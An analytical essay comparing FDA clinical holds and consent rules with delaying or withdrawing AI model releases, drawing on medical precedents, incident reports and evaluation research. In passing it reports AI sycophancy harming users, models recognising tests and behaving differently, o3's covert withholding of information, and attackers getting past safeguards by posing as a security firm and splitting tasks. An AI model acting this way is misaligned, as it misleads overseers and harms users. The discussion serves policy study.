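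People usually defend the clinical hold by saying that trial subjects often can't judge the risk for themselves. Two of the grounds for a hold are a misleading investigator brochure and too little information to assess the risks, and both concern facts that informed consent depends on. The hold is therefore connected to consent largely because it protects the quality of that consent. This doesn't mean the FDA could have such a power only when the people at risk consent.

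The best argument that missing consent strengthens the case for delay applies the earlier a fortiori argument to consent alone. Consent is the main reason for letting people run serious risks. If the state may override the consent of willing subjects to protect them, it has at least as good a reason to protect outsiders, who never consented, from a danger of the same size.

The best reply is that if missing consent were enough to justify delay, hardly anything could go ahead, since drivers, chemical plants and people who publish software flaws all put others at risk without asking them. The case for delay must then depend on how large the danger is, and a drug regulator's practice with consenting patients is little guide to how much danger to strangers the state should tolerate. Besides, when a criminal uses a model to attack a network, the law ordinarily holds the criminal responsible rather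 than the model's developer.

That reply is right that missing consent only matters much when there is a serious danger to consent to, so it cannot replace evidence about the model. But it doesn't save the exposure objection, because it gives no reason to think that missing consent weakens the state's power to delay a release. The criminal's part in the attack may reduce the developer's share of the blame, but the victim still hasn't consented to the risk.

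Consent supports the default to proceed much more than it supports the regulator's power to delay, so its absence mainly weakens the case for letting a model release go ahead when the regulator does not object. Suppose the FDA raises no objection for thirty days, the study starts, and the drug causes unforeseen injuries. The subjects had been told this could happen and had accepted the risk. If a model release causes unforeseen harm to outsiders, they had accepted no such risk, and the regulator's silence is a poor substitute for their consent.

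### When medicine does without consent

American drug law has several exceptions to consent, and how strict they are depends on the danger.

Since the end of 2023, an institutional review board has been able to waive consent for a study with no more than minimal risk. The board must find that the study could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and that the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. The rule requiring sponsors to get the FDA's prior written authorization does not apply to these studies.

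That rule applies to emergency research, for which section 50.24 sets the conditions. A typical subject is an unconscious trauma patient whom doctors must treat before they can reach a relative. The available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, the study must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, and it must be impracticable without the waiver. Researchers must still try to reach a representative or relative in time. Since the patient cannot agree, several other protections apply:

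- consultation with representatives of the communities where the study will take place and from which the patients will come;
- public disclosure of the plans, risks and expected benefits before the study starts, and of the results afterwards;
- an independent committee that monitors the data;
- a procedure for telling patients or their families about the study as soon as feasible, and that the patient may leave it.

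If the study does not meet these conditions, the FDA can put it on hold for that reason alone, as well as on any of the ordinary grounds, under the hold rules on eCFR. So a study without consent can still be put on hold, and the FDA has an extra ground for doing so.

Community consultation is a weak substitute for asking each person. When the FDA wrote the rule in 1996, the consultation and disclosure requirements drew more comments than any other part. FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent 61 FR 51498 (continued)* records that most supported the requirements, but some commenters thought them impossible to fulfil. A trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, illustrates the difficulty. From 2003, researchers in American cities gave it to badly injured people who could not consent. Residents could opt out in advance by wearing a special bracelet, but this helped only those who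 had heard of the trial and kept the bracelet on.

Emergency research is also an imperfect parallel for outsiders, whose position looks worse than the patient's. An unconscious patient is already in danger and may benefit from the treatment, while the owner of an attacked network was fine until the attack. Outsiders may benefit from a model if, for instance, someone uses it to find and fix flaws in software they rely on, but the people who benefit need not be the people who are harmed.

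Another exception covers military operations, for which only the President can waive consent to an investigational drug. The Defense Department must show, among other things, that no satisfactory alternative exists and that it can track the drug to each recipient. It must also give recipients an information sheet, even though they cannot refuse the drug.

### Pig organs and the people around the patient

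In emergency research, the person who has no say is still the patient. Animal organ transplants are a closer parallel to the risk outsiders face without consenting, because an infection from the organ could spread to people with no connection to a trial.

In 1997 Clive Patience, Yasuhiro Takeuchi and Robin Weiss reported that viruses carried in pigs' own DNA could infect human cells in the laboratory. Breeders cannot remove such a virus by keeping the animals clean, because every pig inherits it. People worried that it might adapt to a transplant patient, whose immune system doctors suppress, and then spread to other people. That October the FDA put all American trials of living pig tissue on clinical hold. Before restarting, sponsors had to develop tests for the virus, arrange to screen and follow their patients, and explain the finding in their consent forms.

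The patients in these trials were willing, and for many of them the alternative was bleak. The FDA stopped the trials anyway because of a danger that extended to people outside them, though it had no evidence that anyone had been infected. Two years later, Khazal Paradis and colleagues published tests on 160 people who had been treated with living pig tissue and found no infection. This was some reassurance, since treated patients were the obvious people to check, but by the rule of three an infection rate of up to nearly 2% was still possible.

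Consent did little to address this danger. The US Public Health Service's 2001 guideline calls for recipients to accept lifelong monitoring, never give blood, and tell their intimate contacts about the risk, but the contacts have no veto. A recipient who exercised the ordinary right to leave the study would still pose a risk to others, so protecting outsiders conflicts with that right, which is a basic element of informed consent.

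The clinical hold rules are an awkward fit for risks to outsiders. Their main safety ground is an unreasonable risk to "human subjects", and the ground about missing information also concerns risks to subjects. A pig virus carried by a transplant threatens the recipient first, so the FDA can protect the recipient's contacts by protecting the recipient. But an AI model that helps an attacker may not harm its user, so a hold for AI would need a ground that names outsiders. Other provisions in the same regulations partly cover them. Investigators must report unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects "or others" to the review board, and the FDA can immediately terminate an IND over a danger to "the health of individuals", a phrase that isn't limited to subjects.

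### A live vaccine, first behind a fence

Oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus. Vaccinated children shed it, and it can infect the people around them. This is usually harmless and even useful, because it can immunise them. But where few people are immune, the virus can circulate long enough to regain the ability to cause paralysis. Scientists designed nOPV2, a new vaccine against type 2 poliovirus, to make that change less likely.

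Countries had stopped routine use of the old type 2 oral polio vaccine by the time the new one was ready for human testing, so immunity to that type was falling and an escape of the vaccine virus from the trial could have been serious. In 2017, researchers at the University of Antwerp housed 30 vaccinated volunteers, in two groups of 15, in a closed compound of converted containers for four weeks. Pierre Van Damme and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in 2019. The volunteers had consented to the vaccine, and the compound was meant to protect people outside the trial, who had not.

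Later trials in Belgium and Panama did not isolate participants. The World Health Organization authorised nOPV2 for emergency use in November 2020, and by the end of 2023 countries had given nearly a billion doses. Some risk to outsiders remained. In March 2023 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative reported that strains linked to nOPV2 had paralysed seven children in Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Health authorities kept using nOPV2 because outbreaks from the older vaccine were paralysing many more.

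Nobody could have obtained consent from the contacts of the children who received those billion doses. The campaigns were defensible because researchers had kept strangers out of reach of the virus until they had some evidence about it, and public authorities then weighed the remaining risk against an existing disease. An AI developer can do something like the first part by testing a model on isolated machines. The second part is harder to copy because there is seldom a figure for the harm people will suffer if a model is released three months later, whereas polio authorities could compare the risks of nOPV2 with a known number of paralysed children.

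### Van de Poel's substitute for individual consent

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, has looked for an alternative to consent when a new technology puts whole populations at risk. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he argues that introducing a technology with little operating experience behind it amounts to an experiment on society, because some of its effects will only appear in use. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had earlier proposed informed consent as the test for such experiments. Van de Poel thinks this test fails for three reasons. It may be impossible to identify everyone affected. Asking each of them would let any one person veto the technology, however much it would benefit society. Finally, the information a rational person would need may not exist yet.

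He starts again from four principles of medical ethics and derives 16 conditions, paraphrased here.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits. Someone monitors the risks while respecting privacy. Those in charge can and will adapt or stop the experiment. They contain risks as far as reasonably possible, scale up deliberately, avoid lock-in to the technology, and do not undermine resilience. |
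| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect social benefits. Responsibilities are clear. |
| Respect for autonomy | Subjects have information. Democratically legitimized bodies approve the experiment. Subjects can influence how it runs, and can withdraw. |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or particularly benefit. Hazards and benefits are fairly shared. Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated. |

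The four conditions on autonomy replace individual consent. Approval by a democratic body is a form of collective consent, and van de Poel recognises that a majority could use it to sacrifice a minority. The rights to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it, together with the conditions on justice, are meant to prevent this.

He also contrasts technology with medicine, where he says people usually bear the risks individually. Pig organs and nOPV2 are exceptions, and for both the authorities used something like his substitutes: information for the contacts of organ recipients, and approval of the vaccine by public bodies.

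The framework supports some features of the clinical hold better than others when applied to a model release. A regulator created by Congress could plausibly count as a democratically legitimized body, but if releases proceed by default, it may let a model out without deciding anything. One could answer that the legislature approved the default in advance, though that seems a rather weak sense of approval. Outsiders also cannot withdraw from a world in which other people use the model. Withdrawal can be difficult even for users. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where an employee may have to leave the job to opt out of a system.

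### Research, products and the Zurich experiment

The discussion so far rests on the assumption that releasing a model is enough like running a study for consent to matter. A critic can reply that a released model is a product and so needs no research consent. Part 50, as set out in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, applies to clinical investigations. Once a drug has marketing approval, a patient who fills a prescription does not sign a research consent form, and neither does someone who buys a car. On this view, the absence of research consent for a released model neither weakens the comparison nor supports delay.

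This is correct as a reading of the law, and part of the philosophical literature also supports it. Sven Ove Hansson, in a paper summarised in *Editors' Overview*, wants to keep experiments in the standard scientific sense separate from non-experimental observation, and an ordinary release has no experimental design. But a drug becomes a product by going through trials in which people did consent, and then through the FDA's review of the results. Calling a model a product means that nobody asks for consent, and it does not supply the evidence that a drug's trials provide.

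An experiment on Reddit shows how odd that line can be. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a forum of nearly four million users where people invite others to change their minds, without telling anyone. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments. According to the forum's moderators, whose statement appears in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

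*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' abstract, describes three versions. In one, the models saw only the post. In another, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a different model had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had changed minds in the forum. Posters credited the comments with changing their view in 17%, 18% and 9% of cases, against about 3% for human comments. These results never went through peer review, and they exclude more than half of the 1,061 posts the researchers had answered, because those posts were later deleted.

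The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. Their argument is close to the case for a minimal-risk waiver, although the FDA's rules did not apply. A university ethics commission agreed that the risks were minimal, but still gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that people who take part in a study are providing a service and must be told about the risks, even low ones.

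According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But the university told 404 Media, in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, and that its decisions were not legally binding. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

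The forum's members were outsiders in this report's sense because they did not use the models but were affected by them. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which were all already publicly available, so a marketing firm or political campaign could have run the same accounts. It would have broken Reddit's rules, as the researchers did, but would not have answered to an ethics committee. The members' exposure would have been the same, and probably nobody would have told them afterwards.

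### Why people object to experiments and accept rollouts

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, has studied this asymmetry. In one scenario she and her colleagues used, a hospital director wants to reduce infections from tubes that doctors insert into large veins. He could print safety precautions on the back of every doctor's badge or hang them on a poster. Some participants read that he chose the badges for everyone, others that he chose the posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other for a year and then kept whichever saved more lives. Patients did not consent in any version, but participants rated the experiment as less appropriate than either untested policy. Meyer and her colleagues reported this pattern in 2019 across 16 studies with nearly 6,000 participants, and it was about as strong among better-educated people.

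Researchers disagree about how general experiment aversion is. Nina Mazar and colleagues ran one direct replication and six variations and concluded that the effect "is neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the direct replication reproduced the effect perfectly and that the variations changed the original scenarios in several ways, such as using six measures of opinion instead of one. The basic finding seems sound, but it may not hold for every kind of experiment.

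Meyer's work doesn't fully explain the anger over the Zurich study. Its scenarios compare two policies that people find unobjectionable on their own, whereas many people would object to a fake rape victim in a debating forum whether or not anyone was collecting data. There is also a reasonable case for holding researchers to a higher standard, since they use people to gain knowledge that mostly benefits others. But a company that releases a model also has its own purposes, and it may also learn from what happens to its users.

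*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* points out that online platforms already run randomized comparisons, known as A/B tests, without asking for consent, and that users rarely know about them. If Meyer's finding carries over to AI, a developer that openly gave a new model to a random half of its users to compare them with the rest could expect more complaints than one that moved everybody to it overnight, even though the overnight change would expose twice as many people and leave no comparison group.

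## What is observed during a trial and after a release

The developer of a hosted model can see almost everything its users type, which is more than a drug sponsor learns about a patient's day. This counts against the exposure objection, which holds that doctors closely watch the people in a drug study but nobody watches the people whom a model release exposes. However, the developer has difficulty telling whether the model caused a harm and what happened to the person afterwards.

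### How people watch a drug trial

Before anyone takes the drug in a trial, the sponsor writes a protocol that fixes how many people will take part, what dose they will get, when doctors will examine them and which outcomes will count. The investigators therefore know who took the drug and when, and whom to look for if a subject stops turning up. Most large trials also have a comparison group, whose members take a placebo or an existing treatment. Investigators usually assign people to the groups at random, and often neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking what.

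*IND safety reporting*, section 312.32 of the FDA's regulations in the eCFR, requires the sponsor to report serious problems quickly. If an unexpected reaction kills someone or puts them at immediate risk of death, and there is evidence that the drug caused it, the sponsor must notify the FDA within seven calendar days of first hearing of it. For other serious and unexpected reactions, the sponsor must notify the FDA and every participating investigator within 15 days, counted from when the sponsor decides that the event qualifies. Serious reactions include hospitalization and birth defects, and can include drug dependency. The sponsor must also report animal findings and other people's studies that suggest a significant risk.

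A report requires more evidence of causation when the event is common. One case of liver injury can be enough, because such injuries are uncommon and drugs are a well-known cause. For a common event such as a heart attack, the sponsor has to compare people on the drug with a control group, as in the rofecoxib trial.

In a blinded trial, somebody has to make that comparison without telling the doctors and patients who is taking which treatment. This is usually the job of a data monitoring committee, a group of experts appointed by the sponsor who should be independent of it. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the committee is often the only group that sees the results for each treatment while the trial is running. It can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. The FDA requires a committee only for emergency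 research without consent, but strongly recommends one whenever subjects are at risk of death or serious illness. A committee may be of little use in a short trial, which could end before the committee meets.

Committees normally work with stopping rules that they or the sponsor set in advance, because testing the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. A single test at the usual 5% level will wrongly find a difference between two equally good treatments 5% of the time. Applying that test at five evenly spaced points in the trial raises the chance of at least one false finding to about 14%. Early results therefore have to meet a stricter standard. Under the Haybittle–Peto rule, for example, a trial stops early only for a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. Committees often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for success.

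A recent trial of asundexian, an experimental drug for preventing blood clots, shows what a comparison group can detect. The trial compared asundexian with apixaban, a standard treatment, in 14,810 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Their average age was 74. Reiffel (2025) reports in *Selected Updates in Anti-arrhythmic Drug Therapy and Anticoagulants* that 1.3% of the patients on asundexian had a stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body, compared with 0.4% of those on apixaban. These percentages represent 98 and 26 people, and the trial ended after a median follow-up of 155 days, according to *FXI and FXII in experimental stroke and FXI in clinical stroke trials*.

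A doctor who treated one of those 98 patients would have had little reason to blame the drug, since elderly people with this condition sometimes have strokes on any treatment. Asundexian also looked safer in one respect, with 17 major bleeds against 53. An earlier trial in about 750 people had compared the same two drugs for 12 weeks, but *Factor XI* lists only nine strokes, heart attacks and similar events across its three groups, too few to cause concern. The larger trial stopped on its independent committee's recommendation, according to *Anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation*, and not because of a clinical hold.

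### The FDA's real-time trials

The FDA usually sees trial data much later than the sponsor does. In *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*, Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania says that staff usually copy data from the patient's records into a separate system and send them to the sponsor, which combines the data and submits them to the FDA.

On 28 April 2026 the FDA announced two cancer trials that would report to it in real time: a Phase 2 trial by AstraZeneca in a type of lymphoma and an early trial by Amgen in small cell lung cancer. AstraZeneca's trial uses software that takes data directly from patients' electronic health records (HealthDay, 2026). Sponsors share only the items agreed on in advance with the FDA, not the whole database (Potter, 2026, *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape*).

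Janet Woodcock, who spent 30 years at the FDA and once led it, told Potter that she expects real-time reporting to be useful only in special circumstances. The agency has hundreds of reviewers for many thousands of trials, which investigators and monitoring committees already monitor. In a blinded trial, a reviewer who sees an adverse event as it happens lacks the context to interpret it. Schell notes in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* that nobody has yet shown that real-time reporting will shorten drug development much.

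Woodcock's point about context also applies to AI. Developers of hosted models already get their data in real time, and faster data would not help them work out what caused a harm.

### What the developer of a hosted model sees

The developer of a hosted model can record every request and every answer, although it may agree not to keep some business customers' records. There are too many for people to read them all, so developers use classifiers, programs that score conversations for signs of problems such as hacking, fraud and self-harm. People then investigate some of the accounts whose conversations score highly. Users can also complain, and security companies or the police may send tips.

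Developers publish some of their findings in threat reports. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about thirty targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work. Its staff spent ten days tracing the campaign, banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

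These cases show that developers can sometimes see harm to people who don't use their models. When a model carries out an attack itself, the target's name appears in the logs, which may also contain a record of the theft, so the developer can find out about a break-in before the victim does. But if a fraudster asks for a friendly letter and sends it to a thousand pensioners, the developer sees only a single harmless request. Anthropic also cannot count the attackers it failed to catch, so its reports are poor evidence of how often misuse happens, though they are good evidence that it does.

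Developers publish threat reports voluntarily, but the law now requires some incident reports. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents.

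California's 15-day reporting deadline matches the FDA's, but its law covers far fewer events. These include deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and harm from catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A hospitalization resulting from a user's long conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify, whereas a single hospitalization in a drug trial can require a report. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the drug rules. Companies that sign it agree to report a death within 10 days, and serious harm to a person's health within 15, if their model may have led to it.

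### Comparison and follow-up after release

Developers can create a comparison group by giving a new model to only some of their users, but this helps only if they measure the right thing. OpenAI ran such a test before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily), and it released the update. Within days users were posting examples of the model praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it. The company had compared how much people liked the two versions, and a flattering model can do well on that measure while harming its users.

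Developers also seldom know what happens to a user after a conversation ends. In August 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. Whoever is right, nobody at OpenAI had a trial investigator's duty to find out how he was. The company has since started to alert parents in some emergencies if their account is linked to their child's.

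Once a drug is on sale, the FDA depends partly on doctors, insurers and whistleblowers to notice problems. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argues that few people are in a comparable position to notice problems with AI. It adds that the people an AI system affects most are often not its users, and may not know that an employer or a bank has used it on them. People who don't know this can hardly report an incident, even though California's office must also accept reports from the public.

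### What remains visible after publishing the weights

The developer of an open-weight model does not receive logs when others run it on their own machines. It can count downloads from its own page and see what people publish, such as research papers and modified versions of the model. Companies that run the model for their customers may keep their own logs.

Outsiders sometimes find traces of what users have done with a model. In August 2025 the security firm ESET discovered ransomware that used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published earlier that month, to write attack code as it ran. ESET announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. It was in fact a prototype built by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to a public malware-checking site during their tests. If criminals had written it and kept it to themselves, ESET might have learned of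 it only from a victim's computer. OpenAI's classifiers could not have caught it in either case, because the requests did not go through OpenAI's servers.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any researcher with suitable hardware can test the model and study its inner workings without asking for access. But researchers learn little this way about the people who use the model or the outsiders those users affect.

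### What a hold does to the evidence

When the FDA puts a first human study on hold, the sponsor can't collect the evidence that only human dosing can supply. The sponsor can still test the drug in animals and in the laboratory, and may have to do so to get the hold lifted. But as the FDA said in September 2026, first-in-human trials are essential for determining the proper dose and how the body absorbs the drug.

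TGN1412, for example, caused a reaction in the volunteers that its sponsor had not seen in primates. Researchers later reproduced the reaction in human cells in the laboratory, but by then they knew from the trial what to look for. Someone might have tried the right experiment during a longer hold, but that would have depended partly on luck.

Evaluators could still gather much more of the important evidence during a hold on a model release than during a clinical hold, because they can test the product itself. The developer already has the weights that would serve a billion users. Evaluators can ask the same question thousands of times, connect the model to a simulated company network, and restart the simulation if the model damages something. If the model gives no dangerous answer in 100,000 independent attempts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 3 in 100,000 on the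 failure rate for requests like those tested.

Evaluators can also test some of the things strangers might do to the model. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to train a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It reported that even this version fell short of o3, a hosted model that was already available. A clinical hold prevents the sponsor from giving the drug to new subjects, but a hold on a release need not stop the developer from recruiting volunteers and studying how the model affects them.

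Delaying a model release can therefore yield more information than delaying a drug trial. A government could get results from the actual model throughout a two-month delay, whereas the FDA still has no human data on a drug after a two-month hold on its first human study. This counts against the exposure objection, because the FDA is allowed to delay a study even though doing so holds up the most useful evidence, and a government that delayed a model release would give up much less evidence.

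The advantage depends on somebody using the time to test the model. If the regulator has no access to it and the developer just waits, nobody learns anything. The most obvious tests come first, so the sixth month of delay would probably add less information than the first. Once a hosted model is in use, closing access stops the collection of data on how people use it, much as a hold on a running trial stops new data from subjects.

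### What testing before release can miss

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is hard to study in a laboratory because it may take weeks or months to develop. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, reported a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less socialising with others. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

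That trial is still a partial answer to the claim that only wide use can reveal dependence. Although the model was already public, a developer could run the same design with an unreleased model during a hold. A trial of this size and length would miss rare harms and those that take more than a month to appear.

Wide use is also the only full test of what people will think of doing with a model. The attackers in Anthropic's November report told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Evaluators can try tricks like these, but a few dozen of them will not think of everything that millions of users try.

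A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently. This problem has no real counterpart in pharmacology, because a drug acts on the liver in the same way inside and outside a trial. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a 0.83 probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and human judges scored 0.92. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the best may well match human judges now.

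Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether recognising a test changes what a model does. They trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information, and ran it on 26 evaluations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. They could not rule out that the awareness explained part of the improvement.

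This problem affects some tests much more than others. If experts get working attack code out of a model during a test, then the model can produce attack code, whether or not it recognised the test. Tests that find no problem are less reliable, particularly about how a model behaves when it appears to be unsupervised. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, another month of similar tests will produce more misleading results. To learn more from the delay, evaluators would need more realistic tests, perhaps built from records of real use, or ways to examine what happens inside the model.

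### Thirty days with a drug and thirty days with a model

An FDA reviewer has thirty days to assess an initial IND and relies mainly on what the sponsor has put in it. For a first human study, that means evidence on the drug's pharmacology and toxicology, the clinical plan, and details of the drug's chemistry and manufacture, according to National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times*. The reviewer may find faults in this evidence or in the dosing plan, but the study normally produces no human data during the thirty days. Under a pilot that the FDA opened in September 2026, reviewers can see parts of an application before the thirty days begin, which gives them more time with the same kind of evidence.

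In the same thirty days, a reviewer with access to a model and enough skilled staff could produce new evidence about it. The staff could repeat the developer's most important tests in the first week, then bring in experts in hacking and biology to try to get dangerous help from the model. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the staff could retrain a copy to see how easily the safeguards can be removed. They could even fit in a four-week volunteer study like the one by Fang and colleagues, if the volunteers were ready on the first day and the results could be analysed in two days. They would still know very little about what a year of daily use does to people, or about misuse that none of the experts had thought of.

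## Stopping a drug, withdrawing a hosted model and publishing weights

If testers miss a danger before a model's release, the harm it does depends partly on whether anyone can stop it afterwards. According to the exposure objection, doctors and regulators can stop a drug study, but nobody can stop a model release. That is roughly right for open-weight models and wrong for hosted ones. It also runs together three different things that "stopping" can mean:

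- preventing new exposure, so that nobody else starts to take the drug or use the model;
- ending existing exposure, so that people who already have the drug or model no longer do;
- undoing harm that has already happened.

| | Preventing new exposure | Ending existing exposure | Undoing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-acting drug | Yes. The sponsor stops enrolling and dosing people. | Usually within hours or days, as the body clears the drug. | Sometimes. Many side effects fade, but some injuries last or get worse. |
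| Gene therapy | Yes, in the same way. | Usually not. The altered cells stay in the body. | Rarely. Doctors can treat the consequences. |
| Hosted model | Yes, often within hours. | Yes, though users keep the text and code they already have. | No. |
| Open-weight model | Yes before publication. Afterwards only in part, by closing the main download pages. | No. | No. |

Stopping a drug can come too late to prevent harm. Fialuridine, for example, went on injuring patients after their last dose. The biggest differences are in the middle column of the table, where gene therapy is more like an open-weight model than a pill.

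In trials that began around 2000, doctors in Paris and London treated 20 boys who had been born without a working immune system. They used a modified virus to insert a healthy copy of the faulty gene into the boys' blood stem cells. Most of the boys got much better, but five developed leukaemia years later because the inserted DNA had switched on a nearby gene that promotes cancer, and one of them died. In January 2003, after the second case, the FDA put American trials that altered blood stem cells with the same kind of virus on clinical hold. The hold could protect only people who had not yet been treated, because nobody could remove the gene from those who had.

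The FDA therefore uses the ordinary hold even when it can't end the exposure of people already in the study. It partly compensates with follow-up, which its guidance says should last up to 15 years for therapies that insert genes into a patient's DNA. For years, a committee at the National Institutes of Health also reviewed novel gene therapy trials in public, so one could object that gene therapy was never treated as an ordinary case. But the committee's review added to the FDA's power to impose a hold, and nobody took it as a reason to do without holds.

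### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

Two withdrawals of hosted models give some idea of how stopping works in practice. OpenAI made the first voluntarily. It began rolling out an overly flattering update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use for two days and by Sunday could see something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that Sam Altman promised it to paying users for later on Tuesday.

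OpenAI took about a day to remove the update but longer to decide to remove it, so noticing the problem sooner would have helped more than a faster removal. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a very large number of people probably talked to the flattering version before OpenAI removed it.

The withdrawal caused users little disruption, because a working older version was ready and they were switched to it automatically. But it could not undo the effects of earlier conversations. In a case that Bloomberg reported and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger. Restoring the old model would not have helped a person who really was ill and had taken such a reply seriously.

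OpenAI needed no legal authority to change a model on its own servers, and no official could have made it do so. The company had launched the update despite its expert testers' doubts, and it also decided when to withdraw the update.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The second withdrawal followed a government order. Anthropic had built two products on one underlying model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the sequence:

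- On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released both models.
- On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to deny access to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone.
- On 26 June the government let it reopen Mythos 5 to some American organisations, of which there were over 100 according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
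- On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the dispute over how serious this was. David Sacks said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

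The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that both models were off worldwide by midnight, so Anthropic ended all direct use of the model in less than seven hours. Restoring access took 18 days, during which Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the export controls.

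The order's wording did not require a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic said it could not cut off only foreigners because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The FDA can place a partial hold on a drug study because the sponsor knows who every subject is. A developer can be that selective only if it knows who its users are, which is probably why named organisations were the first to regain access.

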